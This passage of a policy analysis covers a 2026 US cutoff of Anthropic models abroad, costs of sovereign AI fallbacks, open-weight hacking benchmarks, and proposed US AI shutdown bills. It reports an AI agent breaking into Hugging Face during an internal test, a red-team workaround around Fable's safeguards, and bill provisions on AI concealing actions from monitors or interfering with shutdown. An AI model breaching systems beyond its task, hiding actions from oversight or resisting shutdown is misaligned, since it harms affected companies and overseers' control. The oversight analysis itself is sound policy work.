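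Lawyers started advising clients to prepare. Brian Hengesbaugh of the law firm Baker McKenzie told Bracy that companies should plan for AI models becoming unavailable, as they plan for other interruptions. Such planning may be the most common response to the cutoff and the hardest to observe, because a company can add a backup model to its software without announcing it or cancelling its American contract.

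#### Chinese models as a fallback

James Lewis, a technology specialist writing for CEPA in July, argued that the cutoff would send European and Asian customers to China. He reasoned that Europe has too little to offer, while Chinese open-weight models are cheap and safe from a sudden ban. His reasoning is sound, but he gives no usage figures. Reiners is more cautious, saying only that models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi may prove irresistible.

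Some Chinese models can run on Mistral's servers. Mensch says this creates little dependence because the data stays with Mistral. He still considers Chinese models an uncertain long-term choice, because nobody knows when upgrades will come or whether Beijing will restrict exports. Mensch has an interest in saying so, since Mistral sells competing models. His warning is still reasonable for customers who need the newest capabilities, but it matters less to a hospital that would be content with the copy it already has.

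Download counts can't establish how far Chinese models have spread, because one download can serve thousands of people or go unused. Low prices also attract customers who never worried about access, so any rise in the models' popularity after June could have happened without the order.

### Separating the order from everything else

A before-and-after comparison alone can't show that the order caused the changes that followed 12 June, because governments and customers had other reasons to respond in the same way. President Trump's tariffs and demands for Greenland had already given Europeans reasons to leave American suppliers. Reiners also cites American controls on AI chips under both Biden and Trump. On 26 June OpenAI limited its newest model at the US government's request, so even a response that began that summer might have had two causes. AI security incidents in July and the models'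 rapid improvement gave governments more reasons to want control over the AI they used.

The studies of Chinese firms under earlier export controls had unaffected firms to compare them with. The June order covered every foreign country, so it left no unaffected group of allies. A comparison between products would work better. Tariffs and Greenland should make a European ministry warier of all American technology, including office software, while the June order should affect its AI purchases most. Let M be the percentage of new public contracts for AI models that require a non-American fallback, and S the same percentage for office software. With 0 for the period before the order and 1 for the period after it, the estimated effect is

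(M₁ − M₀) − (S₁ − S₀)

Suppose, with invented figures, that M rises from 10% to 25% and S from 10% to 20%. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the order's effect would appear to be 15 percentage points. Subtracting the 10-point rise in S, the figure for office software, leaves 5 points. The true effect could be larger, because the order may also have frightened office software buyers, and the calculation would subtract that part of its effect. M and S would also need to have moved together before June; otherwise, the 5-point difference might only continue an older trend.

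The same comparison could use different kinds of customers. If the order caused a shift, a bank's security team that relied on the newest models should have arranged a fallback sooner, and spent more on it, than a hospital using an older model. Anthropic's revenue by country and quarter would also help, especially with figures for American cloud companies whose services the order did not affect. If European spending on Anthropic's models fell relative to American spending after June, but European spending on American clouds did not, the order would be a likely cause.

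Six months is also a short time. India's PARAM supercomputer took about three years, and the EU's bill would give public bodies up to a year to change cloud provider. The lack of a large shift by December is therefore strong evidence that the order did not set off a sudden rush to build, but only weak evidence against a slow change in what governments buy. The next evidence from the public sector is due in February, when EU leaders return to AI, and in March, when the Commission plans to review progress on the blueprint. A budget line for a fallback model, with a date and an amount, would be better evidence of a shift than another investment target.

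## How much independence states could afford in 2026

The cost of independence from American AI in 2026 varied widely between layers of the technology. A state could adapt an existing model to its national language for a few million dollars, and buy the machines to run a good one for tens of millions. Trying to match the leading American companies would have cost tens of billions, with no guarantee of success. A government alarmed by the June order could therefore afford some kinds of protection but not others.

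### The cost of the frontier

Woodward and Rogoyski collected estimates that a training programme for a 2026 frontier model would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and one for late 2027 would cost $1 billion to $3 billion. Chips account for roughly half to two-thirds of the cost of developing a model, and research staff for a quarter to a half. These are outside estimates with wide margins of error.

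Training also requires a data center. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 advanced chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, but that seems to cover little more than the computing hardware. The brokerage Bernstein priced a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 processors at $5.9 million, with $3.4 million for hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). At those prices, 100,000 processors cost about $4.7 billion, or $8.2 billion with physical infrastructure.

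The largest AI data centers draw a gigawatt, about the output of a big nuclear power plant. Bernstein estimated that one would cost $35 billion, while Nvidia said $50 billion to $60 billion. Bernstein thought Nvidia's figure was for later chips. That fits a newer estimate of $47 billion from Foxconn, a server manufacturer, for a site with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Electricity would add about $1.3 billion a year (Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*). The research group Epoch AI warns that actual costs depend on location, financing and power supply. Five sites of this size were due to open in 2026, each run by a different American company, according to Quartz (2026).

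Even a state that managed to build a leading AI supercomputer would have to keep building to keep up. The performance of the leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months, according to Epoch AI research cited in ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center*. If that pace continued, a national cluster that matched the world's best when it opened would have a sixteenth of the leader's performance three years later.

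### Why followers pay less

Matching an old model is much cheaper than matching the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better training methods alone halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Suppose a company trains a frontier model for $500 million. Two years later, after three halvings, a follower could train an equally capable model for about $63 million, even if chips got no cheaper. If the cost of training a frontier model had meanwhile grown by a factor of 2.4 each year, its average rate since 2016, the leader would be spending about $2.9 billion, and the follower would pay around 2% of that for a model two years out of date.

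A South Korean consortium led by SK Telecom trained a 519-billion-parameter model, A.X K1, from scratch on at most 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips in about 73 days, according to the project list in CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. The main run used no more than 2.7 million chip-hours and, at an assumed $3 per chip-hour, would have cost about $8 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments.

The amount of computing was small by frontier standards. A rough rule is that training takes six operations for each active parameter and each token, or fragment of text. A.X K1 uses 33 billion parameters at a time, and its developers assembled about 10 trillion tokens:

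6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations

That is a fiftieth of the threshold at which the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework would have controlled a closed model's weights. So a country with a capable telecommunications company can train a large model, but should not expect it to rival Mythos. Woodward and Rogoyski also doubt that money alone can buy the know-how the leading laboratories have built up.

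### What governments have bought so far

The Sovereign AI Index is the most careful count of government projects. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published it in April 2026 and updated it in August. Chavez, the critic of the EU's cloud bill, is one of its three authors.

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) leaves out the United States and China and sets three tests for other countries. First, the government must have made a documented commitment and contributed something to the project. Second, it must treat domestic AI as a strategic asset for security, the economy or culture. Third, the project must produce computing capacity, a model or a dataset, with at least $2 million of public money for computing or $250,000 for a model or dataset. If the budget is secret, CNAS judges by the scale of the hardware or model.

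A partnership that exists only in a press release does not count as a project, and neither does an ordinary ChatGPT subscription. But the thresholds are low enough that a small language dataset and a multi-billion-dollar cloud each count as one project, so the number of projects is a poor measure of capacity.

The April edition listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to Chavez's newsletter in Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. By the end of June there were 184 in 67 countries. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 41 new projects in the first half of 2026, down from 51 in the previous six months. The surge therefore came before the order to Anthropic, and the data stop too early to tell whether the order added to it.

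The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI and have produced virtually all the top-ranked models. Among the remaining countries, the ten biggest spenders account for roughly 90% of the investment that governments have disclosed, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. Few countries outside the top ten have disclosed more than a few hundred million dollars. The totals include both announced plans and money already spent, so a single cancelled megaproject could change these shares considerably.

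More than three-fifths of the computing and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner. Four-fifths of those, or about half of all the projects, involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the computing projects.

The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% in April to 37% in the update. Some of these projects have not said whose technology they will use, so the rise may not reflect growing independence. Spain's 1HealthAI, a $97 million health computing centre, lists only Spanish and EU partners and does not specify its processors, which will almost certainly be foreign. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any sovereign computing project outside China being wholly free of American technology in the near term.

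### The UAE, the European Union and India

| | UAE | European Union | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About $148 billion invested at home and abroad since early 2024 | €200 billion target for the InvestAI programme | About $1.25 billion over five years for the IndiaAI Mission |
| Chips | American, with plans for a five-gigawatt campus | Imported, with about 100,000 planned for each gigafactory | Imported, including a supercomputer that the UAE is financing |
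| Models | Falcon, which is open-weight | Mistral's, from a private company | Sarvam and Param2, partly for Indian languages |
| Main remaining dependence | American chips and export conditions | Foreign chips and expensive electricity | Foreign chips and capital |

The three sums are hard to compare. The UAE's figure, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe as reported, includes investments in other countries. The EU's figure is a target, and India's is an approved budget.

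The UAE has spent the most and also accepted a great deal of American supervision. It agreed to limit its cooperation with China, and Washington has assured it a supply of chips. Abu Dhabi's government cloud has a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors. At Bernstein's prices, 4,000 processors and their infrastructure would cost about $330 million, less than a tenth of that budget. Most of the money presumably goes to software and services. The American company Oracle operates the cloud, so Washington could still interrupt it.

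Europe has more control over who runs its machines, but its money may buy less computing power than planned. €30 billion for seven gigafactories is about €4.3 billion each, well short of the $8.2 billion that 100,000 GB200 processors and their infrastructure would cost. Private investors may make up the difference, or the centres may hold fewer or cheaper chips. Colossus 2, a single American site, already has about 550,000 processors, more than five gigafactories with 100,000 each. European industry also pays roughly twice the American price for electricity.

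If India spent its whole five-year AI budget on GB200 processors and their infrastructure, it could buy about 15,000. It has sensibly put some of the money into models for Indian languages, and people use these models in health and education. CNAS counts 11 Indian projects, more than in any other country. Singh and Sengupta worry that India is acquiring machines and models without a coordinated way to update the models, correct their biases and monitor them after release. Without one, a ministry can gradually lose control of a model, even if an Indian company trained it.

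Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, concludes from the cases of India and the UAE that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, but that they do not have to simply depend on the United States or China. India probably gets more independence for each dollar than the UAE, because its language models meet a need that foreign companies may neglect. India would still lose access to frontier models in another cutoff like June's.

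### Running someone else's model at home

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that most states give up on training frontier models and concentrate on inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. A government would run open-weight or licensed models on domestic machines for its most sensitive services. They estimate that the machines would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, that adapting a model to a national language would cost single-digit millions, and that staff and local testing would cost tens of millions a year.

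Testing a fallback model is easy to overlook. A ministry that cannot evaluate models has to rely on the developer's claims about what the fallback can do, and may discover in an emergency that the fallback makes mistakes the American model did not.

Woodward and Rogoyski also advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and to keep an open-weight model in reserve and practise switching to it. The weights should be stored on local disks, because a government could close a download site as easily as it could close a model service.

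Britain is following a version of this plan. Its public AI computing capacity grew about tenfold in the year after January 2025, and British companies are building an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. The supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the government does not claim to match the frontier. They think Britain's remaining risk is mainly diplomatic, since it cannot buy guaranteed access to American models.

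#### A worked example

Suppose a country of 10 million people wants to run its own service on Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in November 2026. Its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, recommended at least 64 processors for the previous version, Kimi K3, so one rack of 72 should be enough to run one copy. The government buys ten racks and divides them between two sites, in case one fails. The rack prices below come from Bernstein, whose figures also imply that each rack uses about 170 kilowatts. The other numbers are assumptions.

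| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | $34 million, replaced every four years | $8.5m |
| Physical infrastructure | $25 million, lasting 15 years | $1.7m |
| Electricity | 1.7 megawatts at $150 per megawatt-hour | $2.2m |
| Engineers and model testers | 60 people at $150,000 each | $9.0m |
| Maintenance, networks and security | 10% of the purchase price | $5.9m |
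| Total | | $27.3m |

If each rack can draft three patient summaries a second and is busy a quarter of the time, the service could produce about 650,000 summaries a day at 12 cents each. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot's own service charges $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output. At those prices, a summary that takes 20,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output would cost 5 cents. A national service this busy would therefore cost a little over twice as much per summary as Moonshot's.

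A little-used national service would be a much worse deal. With two outpatient visits per person a year, the country needs 20 million summaries a year, which would cost $1 million from a rented service. If hospitals were the only users, the national service would cost $1.37 per summary. Even if it were cut to two racks, it would still cost about $13 million a year, because staff costs would not fall. The service makes sense only if many public bodies share it, or if the government values the protection for its own sake.

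A small buyer would probably pay more per rack than an American cloud company. Even if every cost except staff doubled, the total would be about $46 million a year. That is less than half the $100 million assumed for a fallback in the earlier illustration of when building pays, and less than 5% of the $1 billion assumed for full domestic capacity.

A hospital could also run a model on less hardware. DeepSeek's V4 Flash takes up 167 gigabytes (Willison, 2026), so it would fit on two H200 chips with 140 gigabytes of memory each. UMC Utrecht could afford the chips more easily than the staff to look after them at night.

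### Kimi K3 and its successors

Whether an open-weight model is an adequate fallback depends on the task, and hacking is the task that governments have tested most publicly. In July 2026, shortly before Kimi K3's weights became available, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model's hacking ability. They used the simulated company network, where K3 got about halfway through the attack on average, and ExploitBench, where a model must turn 41 known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser into working attacks.

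K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at such tasks (CAISI, 2026). The most serious result is running arbitrary code on the target, which K3 never did and the leading models did on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

These scores have several limits. K3's overall cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the scores suggest. The simulated network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A health ministry can learn almost nothing from a hacking test about how well K3 summarises medical records.

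AISI had separately tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (AISI). According to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, AISI found that open-weight models had narrowed the gap in cyber capability during 2026.

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November (TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026)). *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the model's ExploitBench score as 74.7%. K3 scored 32%, though different test conditions may explain part of the rise. Two closed models on the same list scored higher, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 83% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 100%. Moonshot says it removed cybersecurity data from the training to limit misuse, which lowered the model's score on one internal hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

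The gap was smaller in ordinary computer work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents that work through a command line, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, just below Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and above GPT-6 Astra. But on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 39.4% to Astra's 65.8%. It came 13th overall and first among open-weight models in a ranking based on users' real sessions with AI agents. A finance ministry that switched to K3.1 Pro might hardly notice a difference in its daily paperwork, but a research laboratory probably would.

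The twelve highest-scoring open-weight models in Artificial Analysis's *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* all come from Chinese developers. Europe does have a candidate of its own in Mistral's Large 4. Mistral released its weights in the same week as K3.1 Pro, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. A smaller model may also be enough for a state. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 324 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 341 for K3.1 Pro, with a fifth of the parameters and at about an eighth of the price.

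K3.1 Pro is also open only under certain conditions. A hospital can run it for its own use without charge, but a company that sells access to it and takes in more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. A government that plans to hire a domestic cloud company to run its fallback should make sure any required agreement is in place before it needs the model.

### Chips, future models and updates

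The most common objection to domestic inference is that the chips are still foreign. In the example, an embargo would start to cause problems after four years, when the ten racks need replacing. The country could buy from Huawei instead, which supported K3.1 Pro from the day of its release (IT之家, *华为宣布昇腾 0 Day 支持 Kimi K3.1 Pro 推理部署，2.8 万亿级 MoE 模型能力再进阶*, 2026). Huawei's CloudMatrix384 system costs about $8 million and has nearly twice the raw computing power of Nvidia's 72-processor rack, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America*, but it uses much more electricity. The country would then depend on Beijing for both its chips and its model, and might have to wait behind Huawei's Chinese customers.

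Access to future open-weight models is less certain than access to chips, because developers or the Chinese government could withhold the weights and the US government could interfere. In July 2026, after reports that the US was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, a group writing on behalf of 179 founders and companies objected, and Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others defended open weights in a joint statement. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that such restrictions could leave a state dependent on the US government for both its American model and its Chinese fallback. A stored copy is therefore safer than a hosted one.

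Hosted copies can also run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its capacity. That happened without any cutoff. If Washington withdrew American models from dozens of countries at once, customers who had not reserved machines would probably have to wait.

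A stored copy of a model does not improve, which matters most in security. GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model at hacking tasks in June, but by November at least two open models did far better on the same benchmark. A country that had kept only GLM-5.2 would have had a badly outdated tool for defending its networks within five months. A hospital's model would become outdated more slowly. It would lack information about drugs approved after its training, but the hospital could add that information to each request or retrain the model on it.

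Much useful work does not need a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski say that even in cyber defence, older models can sort through logs, review code and decide which flaws to fix first, though they regard this as a minimum level of protection, well short of parity with attackers. Switzerland's Apertus model, which was trained from scratch, performs below the frontier. But CNAS reports that after the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, it beat Meta's Llama Scout at the job. The case is weaker evidence that fear of a cutoff drives such choices, since a canton would have reason to keep confidential papers on its own machines anyway.

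If many governments take this route, Washington will lose influence over models well before it loses influence over chips. The change had barely started by mid-2026. Of the 25 national model projects that disclosed a base model, 14 used Meta's Llama. Chinese models were largely absent before 2025 but had since reached six countries: Egypt, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE. They reached the UAE despite its agreement with Washington to limit cooperation with China, perhaps because anyone can download Alibaba's Qwen without making a deal with a Chinese company.

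## American plans for a legal power to shut AI down, June to December 2026

In June 2026 no American law clearly let officials shut down a dangerous AI model for all users, which is probably why they used a law about foreigners instead. By December members of Congress had proposed several bills to create that power, but none had passed, and the White House was relying on voluntary agreements with the companies. The outcome matters to other governments because a Dutch hospital that uses a model to write patient summaries would lose them whether the model was shut down for foreigners or for everyone.

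### Voluntary review and the White House Accord

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review. The National Security Agency would test models' hacking abilities by a classified method and decide which to designate as "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Developers and officials would choose those partners together. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

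The order also stated that this review did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Commerce then required licences for Fable and Mythos under the export-control law, which that statement did not cover. A promise about one American legal power therefore does not protect allies from the others.

OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners on 26 June at the government's request, five weeks before the deadline for the review process. A staggered release like this does less harm than a cutoff because nobody loses a model they already use. But the executive order does little for foreign customers who have to wait. It directs officials to help American rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get advanced AI tools, and it doesn't mention allies.

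The review framework was still confidential on 9 September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it. A foreign health ministry therefore could not look up what would lead the US government to hold a model back.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: technical controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee. The companies do not have to use the same auditor or tests.

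A White House task force began work in October and told the laboratories to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December it agreed dates with the six companies, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim" to meet by the January date. If these steps work, they may prevent some of the alarms that lead to cutoffs, but they give the government no new power to stop a model and do not limit the powers Commerce used in June.

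### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act reached the House on 23 July with a sponsor from each party: Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas. One supporter, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, said in a press release from Lieu's office that no law guarantees companies can shut down a system that escapes human control. Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach drew attention to the bill but probably did not inspire its text, since Lieu's copy is dated 13 July.

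The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. A company must obey the Act if it does all of the following:

- runs such a system, or a product that incorporates one
- offers it to others over a network or in a similar way
- earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year

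The Department of Homeland Security could change these definitions every year. They cover more than developers, so the Act could apply to Microsoft because it serves OpenAI's models from its cloud to customers such as UMC Utrecht. The Act probably wouldn't cover a company that only publishes model weights for download.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down. They would also have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days. The bill lists four kinds:

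- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

None of these counts if it happens during structured testing. Unintended conduct counts only if it kills ten people or does great damage, but concealment counts even if it hurts no one. The government would technically have grounds for an order if a model hid one harmless action from its monitor. The main safeguard is that the order must be proportionate to the incident.

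#### Orders, appeals and fines

Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security must first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that an incident has already occurred. The Secretary could then order any of the actions that companies must be able to carry out, from suspending one account to a full shutdown. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* described the bill more broadly than its text supports, as allowing a shutdown of any system judged capable of "catastrophic harm".

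A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If Homeland Security had issued such an order at the time of Lutnick's letter, 5:21 pm on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic would have had until Sunday afternoon to petition. The Secretary would have had five more days to answer, and silence would have counted as a refusal. Anthropic could also have challenged the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

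The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision and no expiry date for the order. A government planning for a shutdown therefore can't assume it would end after 18 days, as the June controls did.

Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating an emergency order. Even the higher fine would be about 11% of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order, which is a stronger threat than the fine.

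### Would the June events have counted as an incident?

On the public evidence, the events that led to the June order would not have met the Act's definition of a covered incident.

Amazon's researchers seem to have found the workaround for Fable's safeguards by red-teaming, which the Act excludes. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. There is no public evidence that anyone used the workaround to cause ten deaths or $100 million in damage, or that Fable hid anything from its monitors. Anthropic did not defy a lawful shutdown instruction either. Officials at first only asked it to withdraw the models, and it complied with the letter within hours.

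The government's best argument would have been loss of control. One of the bill's examples of this is a system that acts against its developer's instructions in a "high-stakes context", which arguably covers a model that helps someone hack after its developer told it not to. But officials would have needed a case from outside testing. Their suspicions about Chinese access would not have helped, because the bill concerns what a system does and does not treat access by the wrong people as an incident.

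Anthropic might also have disputed whether the Act applied to it. If "such technology" means the particular model, Fable had no 2025 revenue because it did not yet exist. If it means all of a company's covered systems, Anthropic would probably have qualified. Congress could and should fix this with a few words, because the newest models are the most likely to alarm officials.

The Hugging Face breach raises a similar problem. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began during an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model. A lawyer could argue that an agent has left the test once it breaks into another company's systems, but the bill does not settle the question.

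The test case matters for allies because the Act would not replace export controls, so Commerce could still use an "is informed" letter. Officials with the same worry could conclude that there was no covered incident and send Anthropic the same letter.

### The Emergency Button bill and the FRONTIER Act

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, but would let the company decide whether to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent. Senator Rand Paul objected, according to A News, and asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as another delay.

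Kennedy's approach should alarm foreign customers the least because it gives Washington no new power over them. It is also the least effective against a company that refuses to act, which is what officials accused Anthropic of in June.

The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, comes closest to covering what happened in June. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The ways a model could contribute to such harm include giving help with a cyber weapon that is not otherwise publicly available.

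If Anthropic trained Fable with more than 10^26 operations, the bill's minimum for a frontier model, officials could have argued that the workaround met this definition. Anthropic would have replied that weaker models could find the same flaws.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Commerce could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, which would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless Commerce made new findings. Every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for ending it, which Lutnick's letter did not do. Commerce would normally have to give the company a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step if the danger was too imminent.

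Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until Commerce issued a final one. A company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and Commerce would have another 30 to hold it and decide. A cutoff as long as the one in June could therefore begin and end before Commerce had to rule on the company's objection.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Emergency Button Act |
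|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Homeland Security | Commerce | The company |
| Trigger | An incident that has occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk | The company's judgement |
| Time limit on an order | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | No government order |
| Court review | Petition within 60 days | Mostly after a final order | No government order |
| Highest daily fine | $20 million | $10 million per violation | Not reported |
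| Latest position | In a House committee | In House committees | Blocked in the Senate |

The FRONTIER Act would be the only law under which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would block much, but not all, of the approach Commerce took in June. Lutnick's letter relied on the risk that the models would reach foreign military-intelligence users, and Commerce might cite that risk again and argue that it is different from an imminent catastrophic risk.

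The bill would also let Commerce aim an order at "categories of persons". Foreigners are an obvious category, so the department could suspend a model for them while Americans kept access. The bill would therefore permit nationality rules, which a shutdown power should make unnecessary, and give such cutoffs a clearer legal basis than the law Commerce used in June.

#### Where the bills stood in December

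The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January 2027, after which he would have to introduce it again. He joins the House Democratic leadership in January, when Democrats take over the agenda, so the bill may do better in the next Congress.

LegiScan lists the *FRONTIER Act* as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee, where the main dispute is over state laws. The original version would have overridden many state rules on frontier AI, while Trahan's outline of 19 November would keep the stricter ones. A week later, Trahan had not published new bill text.

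Three leading senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were also negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models, subject to challenge in court. They had published no text by mid-September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of the Senate's AI bills. Blocking a release would disrupt foreign customers, such as hospitals, less than a shutdown would, because they would not yet depend on the model.

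### What foreign users would get

The AI Kill Switch Act gives foreign users one useful right. A company that receives an order must tell every user and operator, as far as practicable, about the order and how it may affect them. This applies regardless of nationality, so Utrecht or Microsoft should be notified. But the notice comes only after the order, which may take effect immediately.

Homeland Security would have no duty to inform or consult the Dutch government. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers include no such duty either. Commerce would have to inform Congress within three days, but would only have to publish final orders. An allied government might therefore go up to 45 days without an official explanation of why a service had stopped.

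Neither bill requires anyone to keep foreign services running. The AI Kill Switch Act requires Homeland Security to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes its rules. Federal law defines critical infrastructure as systems vital to the United States, so officials would not have to consider disruption to a Dutch hospital, for example, though they could choose to.

The Act could also make it harder for American companies to sell to European governments. It would require companies to maintain a way to disrupt a service, which foreign-owned providers would have to rule out to meet level 2 of the EU's proposed cloud law. The European criteria may not apply to AI models, but a European official who wanted to exclude Microsoft could cite the Act as evidence.

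### Measures short of a shutdown

Most alarms do not require switching a model off. The AI Kill Switch Act directs Homeland Security to consider graduated measures for its rules. These would apply when there was credible evidence that an incident might occur, and they include slowing a model down, disabling one capability, suspending the model, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version.

The difference would be large for a hospital. Utrecht's software drafts its summaries days ahead, so a slower model could still deliver them in time. Disabling help with hacking would not affect the summaries. Moving to an earlier version might make the drafts a little worse, so the hospital would need to check them more carefully for a while. Only suspension or a shutdown would stop the summaries.

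When the controls ended, Fable came back with a filter against the technique Amazon had found. Adding that filter was close to disabling one capability. If officials had been able to order a restriction on only cybersecurity requests, they might have left the rest of the model running while Anthropic built the filter. That might not have worked, because a new restriction may not be reliable either on a model with broken safeguards.

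Rasser makes the fullest case for graduated remedies. He wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with its own staff, money and emergency powers, protected from political and industry pressure. The usual objection is that companies would capture such an agency. Rasser answers that the June process was already open to capture, since one company's unvalidated claims about another's product led to a worldwide shutdown. The accuser, Amazon, had little to gain from the shutdown because it is an investor in Anthropic, but the next accuser might be a competitor.

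Rasser would also work towards mutual recognition with allies, which presumably means the United States and its partners would accept each other's safety reviews. This would address allies' complaint more directly than the bills do. A Dutch agency that had helped assess a model would have its own evidence of the model's danger, and might agree that Utrecht should stop using it. But mutual recognition would not oblige Washington to wait for the agency to agree.

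### Would a law reassure allies?

The case for a law is that allies can plan around a published standard. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman argues that without a law, the government can regulate AI companies only by improvising with export controls and similar powers. He warns that other countries may choose AI sovereignty even if their alternatives to American AI are worse. A law with defined triggers, written reasons and court review would give them a better basis for judging the risk of relying on American AI than Lutnick's letter did.

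A shutdown power is also less threatening than a cutoff in some respects. If a model is out of control, the Dutch government would probably want it stopped too. American customers would lose the service as well and press for its return.

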